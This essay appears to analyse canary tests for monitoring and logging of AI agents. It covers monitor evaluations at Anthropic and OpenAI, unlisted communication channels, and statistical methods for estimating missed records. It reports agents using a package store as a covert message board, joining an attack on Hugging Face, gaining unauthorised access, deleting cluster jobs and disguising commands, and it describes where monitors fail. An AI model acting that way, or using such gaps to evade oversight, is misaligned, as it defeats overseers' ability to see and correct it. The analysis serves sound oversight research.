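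Canaries on a fixed schedule can limit how long an outage lasts before anyone notices. Let the engineers send one every $T$ minutes, treat it as missing after a timeout of $W$ minutes, and raise an alert after $k$ misses in a row. If recording stops at a random moment, the first canary to fail comes $T/2$ minutes later on average. The remaining $k-1$ misses take another $(k-1)T$ minutes, and the last canary has to time out, so

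$$\text{mean delay}=\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)T+W$$

With a canary every ten minutes, a five-minute timeout and an alert after two misses, the mean delay is 20 minutes.

Waiting for a second consecutive miss before alerting reduces false alarms. If a healthy channel loses 1% of its canaries at random and one is sent every ten minutes, there will be about 1.4 isolated misses a day. If each one triggered an alert, people would soon ignore the alerts. Two misses in a row would occur by chance only about once every ten weeks.

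The formula applies to a complete outage. If a fault destroys half of the records at random, it takes six canaries on average to get two misses in a row, and the mean delay rises to an hour. If it destroys a tenth of them, the delay is about 18 hours. Counting misses over a longer period works better for small losses. An alert after six misses in a day would detect the 10% loss in about ten hours. Very short outages can go undetected, since a two-minute outage has an 80% chance of falling between two canaries ten minutes apart.

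Canaries could have alerted Microsoft much sooner to its loss of customers' security logs in September 2024. According to the review quoted by Help Net Security, the failure began at around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft noticed it on 5 September, between 49 and 73 hours later. On an affected machine, the ten-minute schedule would have raised an alert about 20 minutes after uploads stopped. Hourly canaries with an alert after three misses would have raised one in less than three hours.

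Detecting the failure quickly mattered because the logs weren't lost immediately. According to Microsoft's review, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the part of the monitoring program that uploads logs gradually locked up, while the rest kept working and saved logs to a cache on the machine. Restarting the program made it upload whatever the cache still held, but if the cache filled up before a restart, new entries permanently overwrote the oldest ones. If a cache could hold 24 hours of logs, an alert within 20 minutes would have left plenty of time to restart the program and save everything. An alert after 49 hours would have come too late to save the first 25 hours of logs.

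However, the canaries would have detected the bug only if they ran on affected machines, because only some of the monitoring programs had stopped uploading. If the bug affected 1% of machines, canaries on ten randomly chosen machines would have had a 90% chance of missing it, and Microsoft would have needed them on about 300 machines for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Counting the records that arrive from each machine would also help, because it covers every machine and would reveal any whose logs suddenly stopped.

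Customers also have reason to run their own canaries, such as a test sign-in that should appear in their logs. A Microsoft vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by reversing a change to the service and had informed all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers that had lost data but had not heard from Microsoft.

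Long outages still happen. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports that a background task delivering Microsoft 365 telemetry to the company's monitoring service stopped working properly on Saturday 24 January. WatchGuard fixed it 56.5 hours later, on Monday night. The fault affected only some of the detections based on that telemetry, so a canary testing an unaffected detection could have passed throughout.

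A channel can also fail again after a repair. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, had not logged certain administrative actions, such as changes to how an agent was shared. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, but Datadog later found that two of the four event types it had reported were again being logged inconsistently, and they still were in March 2026. If such a channel recorded half of these actions, a single canary would pass half the time.

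The engineers therefore shouldn't combine passes from before and after a software update, and have to restart the count from zero after each one. Between updates, they can base the estimate on the most recent 300 canaries. At one every ten minutes, these take 50 hours to collect, so a 1% limit on the loss rate describes roughly the past two days.

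## Whether test actions stand in for real ones

Engineers use canaries to estimate how often test actions are recorded, but an investigator wants to know how often real actions are recorded. Applying the estimates to real actions assumes that a test action is as likely to leave a record as the real action it represents. Running more canaries narrows the margin of error around the canary rate but doesn't make this assumption any safer, so the estimate may still be wrong for real actions.

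Let $e$ be the share of real actions that happen in conditions no canary reaches, such as on a neglected type of machine. Let $r_c$ be the recording rate for canaries and $r_e$ the rate in the untested conditions. If canaries and real actions fare equally well everywhere else, the recording rate for real actions is

$$r_a=(1-e)\,r_c+e\,r_e$$

If a tenth of real actions happen where no sensor works, $r_a$ can't exceed 90%, even if thousands of canaries have all left records.

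### How a test can differ from real work

Test actions may run under a different account from real ones. If an administrator adds a filter rule that drops everything from the test account to reduce clutter in the log, every canary will fail even though the sensor still records the agents. Someone will probably investigate and find the rule. A filter that drops events from a real account is harder to notice, because canaries from the test account keep passing.

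Anthropic had a fault like this for eleven months. The company uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons and log what they flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the fault, citing a risk report that Anthropic published in August. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging on platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026. A test request from an ordinary customer account would probably still have triggered the classifiers during that time.

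Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. One of its models flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An exemption can also apply to one person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out about the agents because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Canaries run from a colleague's account could have passed without revealing that this employee's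 use was not logged.

The test machine can also differ from the real ones. Engineers often test on a fresh server built from a standard image, with the current sensor and a supported kernel. A server that has been running for a year may have an older sensor, or a kernel that puts Falcon into its safe mode, so a pass on the fresh server is little evidence that the old one would pass.

People can also be wrong about what environment they have built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in another organisation's test environment, although the evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic had monitoring for its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that this monitoring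 missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Canary actions among the coding agents would therefore have tested monitoring in the wrong environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every security evaluation.

Testers also tend to favour the implementation that is easiest to script, which on the company's servers is the Write tool. Suppose all 300 test writes use it and leave records. If a new model then makes a fifth of its file writes through scripts, and the sensor misses those, the recording rate for real file writes falls to 80%, while the rate measured with canaries stays at 100%.

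Advance warning can distort a result even if the test action is realistic. If the engineers announce a test for Tuesday, whoever looks after the forwarder may restart it that morning and clear a fault that has been losing records since Friday. The result will then be accurate for Tuesday but won't reflect the records lost over the weekend. Warnings matter even more when a test includes human reviewers, because people who expect a test alert are likely to read alerts more carefully.

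### How AI companies test their monitors

AI companies rely on tests of this kind to judge whether they would notice one of their own agents doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines systems in which an AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags suspicious activity for people to review. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about such systems. Both test them with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take.

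A constructed transcript is an injected event that tests the reviewing stage but not the sensor, because no agent performs the action and no harness records it. For example, engineers might write a transcript in which an agent changes a file in `/etc`, and the monitor might flag it because of the file's path. If the harness leaves file paths out of its log in real sessions, the monitor could flag every constructed transcript of this kind and miss every real case. To include the sensor, the engineers would need to have an agent perform a harmless version of the action in a working sandbox and give the monitor whatever transcript the harness produced.

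Anthropic published detailed figures in April 2026, in a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. They include results for a monitor that reads both the prompts an agent receives and its responses:

| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Constructed to show dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Models attempting side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a test environment | 94% to 97% |
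| People playing the attacker in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal sessions chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| An outside tester's best attack strategy | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The outside tester, from the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of the new ones the tester found. These figures range from 0% to 100%, which is a good reason not to treat any one of them as the monitor's detection rate.

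The real sessions are the most relevant comparison, but there are only seven. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 7 runs from 36% to 92%. An earlier version of the monitor had flagged 92% of the constructed transcripts and 6 of the 7 real sessions, so the newer version did better on the constructed transcripts but not on the real sessions. A difference of one session could easily be chance, but the improvement from 92% to 100% on the constructed transcripts is weak evidence that Anthropic became better at catching real misbehaviour.

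GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic's published rates count flags, not cases that reach human review. After the monitor flags a transcript, a second stage removes 95% of the flags and summarises the most concerning of the rest. Researchers then review about 50 agent sessions a week. Anthropic reported one small test in which it put the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's real traffic, and the second stage passed four on. That result is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 38% to 96%. Anthropic did not run a similar test for its other monitor, which reads only the agents' responses. It also regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many true cases they remove.

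In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage surfaced neither, probably because it concentrates on behaviour that could lead to much greater harm. A score based on flags would count both incidents as successes.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), which summarises Anthropic's August report, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Some filtering is unavoidable because people can't read 1% of all the traffic in a large AI company, but the detection rate that matters for safety is still the rate after filtering.

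OpenAI, which monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, instead compared its monitor with employee reports. It reported that the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, obviously in 20 cases and subtly in 80, and employees report 15 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones will flag all 15 reported cases but miss 80% of the misbehaviour. Employees also can't report what happens in sessions that nobody watches, where a company most needs a monitor. The comparison would reveal a very poor monitor, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

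GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those transcripts that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the second and third figures are informative only if they do.

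Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough chance that a one-step attack leads to an escalation, if attacks are as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, sends 80% of attacks to review and escalates 75% of those, the chance is 54%. The first figure can vary enormously between deployment types, which is why the breakdown by type is important. In April, Anthropic's prompt-and-response monitor sampled 25% of potentially consequential tool calls from the most common harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. At 0.2%, the chance falls to 0.12%. Longer attacks have more chances of entering the sample, and Anthropic's other monitor covers some of the same traffic. Since April, Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

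All five recommendations concern model outputs and what happens to them afterwards, so a company could follow them all and still not know whether it had recorded the file changes made by a script an agent launched.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have much more experience of checking whether injected tests predict real performance. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. Because the added item never went through the X-ray machine, a fault that made real knives hard to see would leave the projected knives clear.

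*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. The covert tests are canary actions because the machine has to scan the item before the screener can see it.

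The scores predicted the covert results. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. The average detection rate in covert tests was 79%, so a screener scoring one standard deviation above average would detect roughly 85%. An earlier study, from 2017, had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

Airport screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. Some projected images are probably too easy, and in earlier research at another airport, screeners considered about a third of the projected images there unrealistic. Detection scores on projected threats are therefore useful for comparing screeners but not for estimating how many weapons get through.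 Canaries can have the same limitation. If they overstate coverage of real actions by about the same amount for an old and a new sensor, they may still correctly show that the new one records less.

The projected threats also became less informative over time. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for telling stronger performers from weaker ones. In the last six months, 189 were needed. Average scores had risen, so most screeners were near the top of the scale and differed little from one another. They may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the images, but the data don't show which. A fixed set of canaries could also become less informative, because engineers repair whatever makes the known tests fail. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

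Screeners knew that the system was measuring them, but not which bags contained a projected threat. The projections also affect performance, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Airports use these fictional threats partly to keep screeners alert, and at this airport 2.9% of bags had one. If an AI company inserted many synthetic attacks into its reviewers' work for a week and then stopped, it would probably measure a higher detection rate than the reviewers achieved in the following months, when attacks were rare.

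The covert tests are also an imperfect standard, because the airport's own quality control team chose and placed the items, and a real smuggler might choose differently.

### Making tests more like real work

Inserting canaries into ordinary work removes several differences between test and real actions. Engineers can choose real agent sessions at random and have the harness perform one extra file write in each, instead of running a script from a test account. The canary then has the same account, machine, sandbox and load as the session's real actions. If the chance of choosing a session is proportional to its number of actions, canaries will occur under each condition about as often as real actions do.

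The extra file could break someone's software or confuse the agent, so the engineers need a safe place to put it. But a special test folder may have its own filter rule, which would bring back the original problem. The engineers also can't choose sessions they don't know about. A list based on Anthropic's logs would not have included the employee whose agents deleted the jobs.

Random timing also makes tests harder for an operator to prepare for, but it doesn't help if every test uses the same account. The engineers should choose the account, implementation and host at random too.

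Choosing implementations in realistic proportions is difficult because the log, the obvious source for those proportions, omits whatever the sensor misses. If the sensor misses every file write made by a script, agents will appear to write files only with the Write tool, and engineers who rely on the log will test only that. They should run a minimum number of canaries for every implementation they know of, including any that never appear in the log.

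Unannounced tests prevent special preparation, but a few people have to know about each test so that they can clean up and stop an unnecessary emergency response. Other staff may learn to recognise tests, especially if the file name contains the word "canary". A random string is a better marker, provided the people being tested can't see the list of strings. Airports use covert tests partly because screeners who see threats only as projected images may relax once the system reports that a bag contains no fictional threat, even though the bag could still contain a real one.

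Replaying past incidents tests a monitor on events that no test writer had to imagine, such as the seven real sessions in Anthropic's evaluation. People or other systems often found such incidents without the monitor's help. This matters because a monitor should score well on incidents it found itself. Even independently found incidents tend to be the noticeable ones, as with the reports from OpenAI's employees. Engineers should also withhold some incidents from whoever adjusts the monitor. If developers adjust it until it flags five known incidents, a score of five out of five is no evidence that it would flag a sixth.

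## Why passed tests say little about untested channels

Running canaries inside randomly chosen agent sessions makes them more like real actions on the channels the engineers know about, but it doesn't help with channels they have missed. Suppose the company's agents install software from a shared package store, where one agent can leave a note for another to find. The engineers know that agents communicate through a messaging tool, but nobody has thought of the package store as a way to communicate. They could send 3,000 canaries through the messaging tool, find a record of every one, and still not know whether the store holds any notes.

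Many people would treat 3,000 passes as at least some evidence that the system has no hidden channels. The argument that this evidence is very weak goes as follows:

1. A test bears on the channel it uses and on any stages that other channels share with it.
2. Testers choose their tests from a list of channels they know about.
3. The people who built the sensors worked from much the same list, so a channel with no test probably has no sensor either.
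4. The tests are therefore about as likely to pass if an unlisted, unrecorded channel exists as if none does, and passes barely change the probability that there is one.

A canary tests only the components it passes through. A canary message passes through the messaging tool, the harness's log, the forwarder, the parser and the index. The last three could also handle a record of a note in the package store, but only if a sensor had written one.

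Nobody can write a test for a channel they haven't thought of. Testers also leave out channels they know about, because the tests would be awkward to write or another team runs that part of the system. Chan and colleagues, for example, tested 44 of more than 300 system calls.

The claim that sensors and tests come from the same list is the most open to dispute, and the number of gaps that testing finds depends heavily on it. Suppose a system has 100 channels and its sensors cover 90 of them. If the testers choose 90 channels independently of the sensors, they will test about nine of the ten uncovered channels. Those tests will fail, leaving about one gap hidden. If the testers use the sensor developers' list instead, every test will pass and all ten gaps will stay hidden. When every test passes on the first attempt, there is therefore reason to check where the list came from.

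In security monitoring, detection rules, Atomic Red Team's tests and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's list of implementations overlap heavily because they all draw on ATT&CK. A behaviour that ATT&CK leaves out could easily be missing from all of them. Inside a company, logging and testing can be even more closely linked, because the engineer who decides which agent tools to log may also write the tests.

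### Four gaps and how they came to light

Linux 5.1, released in May 2019, introduced io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue many file and network operations for the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each. Linux Audit recorded system calls, so it could miss operations requested through io_uring. Audit gained support for io_uring in Linux 5.16, released in January 2022. Between those releases, a canary that wrote a file with ordinary system calls could have passed every time, even though Audit could miss the same write made through io_uring.

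Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files it used. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was trying to generate audit entries to test one of the company's features, and found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry. Microsoft fixed the fault that August. Korman's requests worked much like canary actions, and they exposed a gap in a well-known channel. Varied tests of a known channel can therefore find unexpected gaps, but a tester who always made the same kind of request might have seen only passes.

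The package store in the opening example has a real counterpart. OpenAI ran AI agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them apart, but the agents all installed software from one internal package store, Artifactory. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used the store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

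The practice had started two months earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message board several times before they understood its importance:

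| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders connected it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
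| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and agents built a new message board |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation, and responders disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages |

According to OpenAI, even after the shutdown on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

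This case is good evidence that lists of channels can be incomplete, but weaker evidence that unlisted channels go unrecorded. OpenAI trains its models to message one another through an official collaboration tool, and canaries sent through that tool would not have revealed the notes in Artifactory, a package store. But many of the notes survived. METR had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, although it says a small fraction of the activity was missing. For most of this traffic, the problem was that nobody had decided to look for messages in a package store.

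The fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms fits the argument more closely. For eleven months, nobody received a record of what the bioweapon classifiers flagged there. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the fault was still present. The Next Web quotes its later admission that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the platforms were missing from both the list of places to check and the classifiers' log. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the fault after publishing the February report. Neither outlet explains what led to the discovery.

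We can't reliably estimate how common hidden channels are from cases like these. When a scheduled canary reveals a gap, engineers usually repair it and nobody writes about it. Gaps that nobody has found are also missing from the sample. The cases do show that capable organisations can overlook a channel for months or years while their tests of other channels would have passed.

### Two histories with the same records

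Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, formalizes the problem. An auditor checks a claim, such as "a person approved every email the agent sent outside the firm", by applying a rule to the available records. The rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

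Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim that the agent sent only approved emails is true only in the first.

Let $R(w)$ be the records that the rule reads in history $w$, and let $v$ be the verdict it returns. Since the verdict depends only on the records,

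$$R(w_1)=R(w_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v(R(w_1))=v(R(w_2))$$

A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both histories, because "supported" would be wrong in the one with the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it. This proves what Zhao calls the same-records lemma.

Canary tests of one channel can't show whether agents are using another channel that no sensor records. Suppose company policy allows agents to message each other only through the messaging tool. In one possible history they obey, and in the other an agent also leaves a note in the package store, where no sensor records it. If the engineers send 3,000 canaries through the messaging tool, they add the same 3,000 records to both histories. The records were identical before the test, so they are still identical afterward, and the engineers can't use them to tell which history occurred.

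An auditor's independent records are those that the agent and its operators can't control. Zhao concludes that if a violation could always occur without changing these records, no sound rule can ever return "supported". Contradicting the claim is easier, because one authenticated email is enough if a complete record of approvals contains no approval for it.

The lemma depends on Zhao's model, in which the agent and its operators may leave an action out of the records but never record one that didn't happen. This assumption is generous to the agent. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had in places made one command look like another. Allowing false entries would make an auditor's job harder, because even more histories could produce the same records.

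A more important limitation is that soundness requires a rule never to be wrong, whereas engineers usually accept some chance of error, such as the 5% in a 95% confidence limit. The lemma shows that passed tests can't prove there is no hidden channel, but it doesn't address whether they make one less likely.

### How much passes change the probability

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the system has an unlisted, unrecorded channel, and let $T$ be the event that every test passes. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ after the passes:

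$$P(H\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(T\mid H)\,P(H)+P(T\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose the engineers start with a 20% probability that there is a hidden channel ($H$). If the tests are equally likely to pass ($T$) whether or not it exists, $P(T\mid H)$ and $P(T\mid\text{not }H)$ cancel out, and the probability stays at 20% however many tests pass. More canaries give a tighter limit on the messaging tool's loss rate, but they don't change the probability that agents have another way to communicate.

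In practice, the two probabilities may not be equal, because passes also say something about the team. A careful team is more likely to have working sensors, and it is also more likely to have thought of every channel. To see how much difference this could make, suppose a system passes all its tests with probability 0.9 if it has no hidden channel and 0.6 if it has one. Among 100 companies like this one, the results would be:

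| | Hidden channel | No hidden channel | Share with a hidden channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Every test passes | 12 | 72 | 14% |
| At least one test fails | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The passes reduce the probability from 20% to 14%. This is a real improvement, but a poor reason to tell a regulator that the agents have no other way to communicate.

The result is consistent with the same-records lemma. Of the 84 companies that passed, 12 have a hidden channel, and an auditor cannot identify them from their test results. Hidden channels are less common among the companies that passed than among all those tested because companies with poor systems failed more often.

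Repeated rounds of testing mostly provide the same evidence about the team, so they reduce the probability less than independent rounds would. If each of ten rounds provided new evidence as strong as the first, the probability would fall from 20% to 0.4%.

A more detailed version of the example shows the limit. Suppose 68 of the 100 companies have careful teams, and four of those still have a hidden channel. The other 32 have careless teams, and 16 of those have one. Careful teams always pass, while careless teams pass half the time. These assumptions produce the figures in the table. If a second round uses new tests that careless teams also pass half the time, the probability that a passing company has a hidden channel falls from 14% to about 11%. After many such rounds, nearly all the companies still passing have careful teams, and the probability settles at 4 in 68, or 6%. Further passes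 can't reduce it, because they are only evidence that a team is careful, and careful teams sometimes miss a channel. If the second round just repeats the first set of tests, the probability may not fall at all.

These inputs are invented. The starting probability affects the result more than the passes do. With the same 0.9 and 0.6, a starting probability of 50% falls to 40%, and one of 5% falls to 3.4%. Two engineers who disagree about whether hidden channels are likely will therefore still disagree after every test passes.

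A failure is more informative in this example. It raises the probability of a hidden channel from 20% to 50%, even though the failed test was on a known channel, because it suggests that the team is careless. Repairing the known channel doesn't remove that concern. Anthropic reasoned similarly after it found and fixed the fault on its contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, it concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

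### Stages that several channels share

A fair objection to the argument is that channels often have a lot in common. If an unlisted channel involves writing files, a kernel sensor that watches all file writes might record it even if nobody planned for it. Canaries that write files would then also be evidence about the unlisted channel, because they would show that the sensor and the rest of the pipeline were working.

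Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unlisted channel exists, and a 50% chance that the existing sensors would observe it if it did. Before testing, there is also a 10% chance that a fault in the shared pipeline is losing every record. An unlisted channel would go unrecorded if the sensors didn't observe it (50%), or if they did but the pipeline lost the record (50% × 10%, or 5%). The chance that an unlisted, unrecorded channel exists is therefore 20% × 55%, or 11%. If canaries rule out the pipeline fault, that chance falls to 20% × 50%, or 10%.

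The reduction is larger if the engineers seriously doubted the pipeline before testing. With a 50% chance of a fault, the same calculation gives 15% before the tests and 10% afterwards. Testing a newly installed system can therefore reveal quite a lot about untested channels. Once the engineers are confident in the pipeline, further passed tests lower the figure very little, because the remaining 10% comes entirely from channels that no sensor observes.

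This objection also gives engineers a reason to put sensors where many channels meet. The harness's log of the Write tool covers one way of writing a file, whereas a kernel sensor may also observe files written by a script or extracted from an archive. The io_uring case shows the limits of this approach. Its file operations ran in the same kernel as ordinary writes and could affect the same files, but they did not pass through Linux Audit's hooks.

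### A good track record

Finding no hidden channels is better evidence that none exist the harder a team has looked for them. A company that has run agents for two years without discovering one might argue that 0.9 and 0.6 underrate its team. But if the team never searched, it would probably have found none even if they existed.

For example, Claude models reached real computer systems without permission during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar notes that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The earliest case the review found had gone undetected for about three months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that another case, from January, came to light only in August. The transcripts existed throughout,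 so this was mainly a failure to review records, but the evaluations had looked clean until somebody searched, and the first search missed a case.

A record from ordinary work may also stop being relevant when the work gets harder. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other routes. A canary usually asks an agent to do something easy, like writing a test file, so the agent has no reason to look for another route. The company's engineers could add some impossible tasks and watch what the agents try, but they would need a secure environment.

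An agent could also choose a route because nobody monitors it. thezvi quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its monitoring doesn't cover some uses of agents, and that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict these gaps. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, they didn't name these gaps, which is mildly reassuring about those models. But if a later model did work them out, its good behaviour on monitored routes would be weak evidence of how it behaved elsewhere.

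Where the tests come from matters more than how many have been passed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misaligned AI is low, partly on the grounds that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. thezvi objects that having an answer to these eight is good evidence about unlisted dangers only if the eight serve as a held-out test, meaning one the developers hadn't specifically prepared for.

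Coverage tests have the same weakness when the people who built the sensors also choose the tests. A search by outsiders who haven't seen the list can be much more informative. Suppose such a search has a 50% chance of finding a hidden channel if one exists. If it finds nothing, the probability that there is a hidden channel falls from 20% to 11%, a bigger reduction than the company got from passing all its tests. If the search has a 90% chance of success, the probability falls to 2.4%. It is hard to know how likely a search is to succeed, but statistical methods try to estimate this from the results of several independent searches.

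### Systems with a complete list of channels

The argument is much weaker if the engineers can list every channel. Suppose a customer service agent can only look up an order, issue a refund or pass the customer to a person, and each of these is a separate function in the harness. If the engineers test all three and the agent has no other way to affect anything, no channel is left untested. They still need enough canaries to estimate how reliably each function leaves a record.

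Even a coding agent has one interface that is easy to list, because all of its requests pass through the harness or model server. But a complete record of those requests can leave out what a script does after the agent launches it.

A complete list can still be too coarse. Programs use io_uring through three system calls, so a full list of Linux's system calls made after May 2019 would have included them. But those three calls give access to dozens of kinds of operation, including reading and writing files. An engineer who tested each call once and found a record could have marked the whole interface as covered without checking whether the log identified the operations performed through it.

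The list may also describe what an operation is for but omit what else it can do. METR found that agents could post on the main message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, so one agent could see traces of what another had done. A complete list of permitted operations would have included the ones the agents used, but to find the channel, someone would have had to check whether each operation left behind anything another agent could read.

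Finally, the boundary around the system has to block any route out that isn't on the list. OpenAI designed its sandboxes so that agents would get software through internal services instead of contacting public sites directly, so the routes out should have been fairly easy to list. OpenAI reports that agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Zhao makes the related point that proving a claim true would take something like a gateway that no action can bypass. Closing off other routes can therefore make coverage tests much more informative, but a canary sent through the gateway doesn't test whether anything can get around it.

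Even a complete list can go out of date. If engineers had listed and tested every way of writing a file on a Linux server in April 2019, then upgraded the server in May to Linux 5.1, which added another way, their list would have been incomplete as soon as the server restarted. Every test on the list could still have passed.

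## Statistical estimates of what was missed

A search that finds no hidden channels is reassuring only if it would probably have found any that existed. Several statistical methods use what a search found to estimate what it missed. Most come from ecology, where biologists use the fish they have caught in a lake to estimate how many are left. For telemetry, these methods are good at showing that a list of channels is incomplete, but much worse at showing that it is complete.

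### Error seeding

According to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*, Harlan Mills, a programmer at IBM, proposed error seeding in 1972. Someone plants known faults in a program without telling the testers. The share of planted faults that the testers find then serves as an estimate of the share of real faults they find. If they find $s$ of $S$ planted faults and $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

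$$\hat N=\frac{nS}{s}$$

Suppose the company wants to know how many notes its agents have left for one another in shared files. The engineers plant 50 canary notes, and reviewers who don't know about them find 45 of these and 18 real notes. Since the reviewers found 90% of the planted notes, there were an estimated 18/0.9, or 20, real notes, and the reviewers probably missed about two. The Wilson interval for 45 out of 50 runs from 79% to 96%, which gives a range of 19 to 23 real notes. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because luck also affected how many of the real notes the reviewers found.

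*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) points out that the method assumes the planted items resemble the real ones. If the reviewers found 90% of the planted notes but only 18 of 36 real ones, the method would estimate that there were 20 real notes. This error is likely because the engineers can plant notes only in places they know about. Airport screeners also found a larger share of projected threats than of real items.

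Planting only a few items causes another problem. If the engineers plant one note and the reviewers find it, the formula implies that they found every real note too. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* describes a test that Mills added for this case, in which the reviewers search until they have found every planted note. Suppose they have found no real notes by then. If there were one real note, as hard to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the sequence of finds. With $M$ planted notes, the chance that it would come last is $1/(M+1)$. This is 50% with one planted note and 5% with 19, so the engineers need to plant at least 19 to conclude with 95% confidence that there are no real notes of that kind.

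### Capture-recapture

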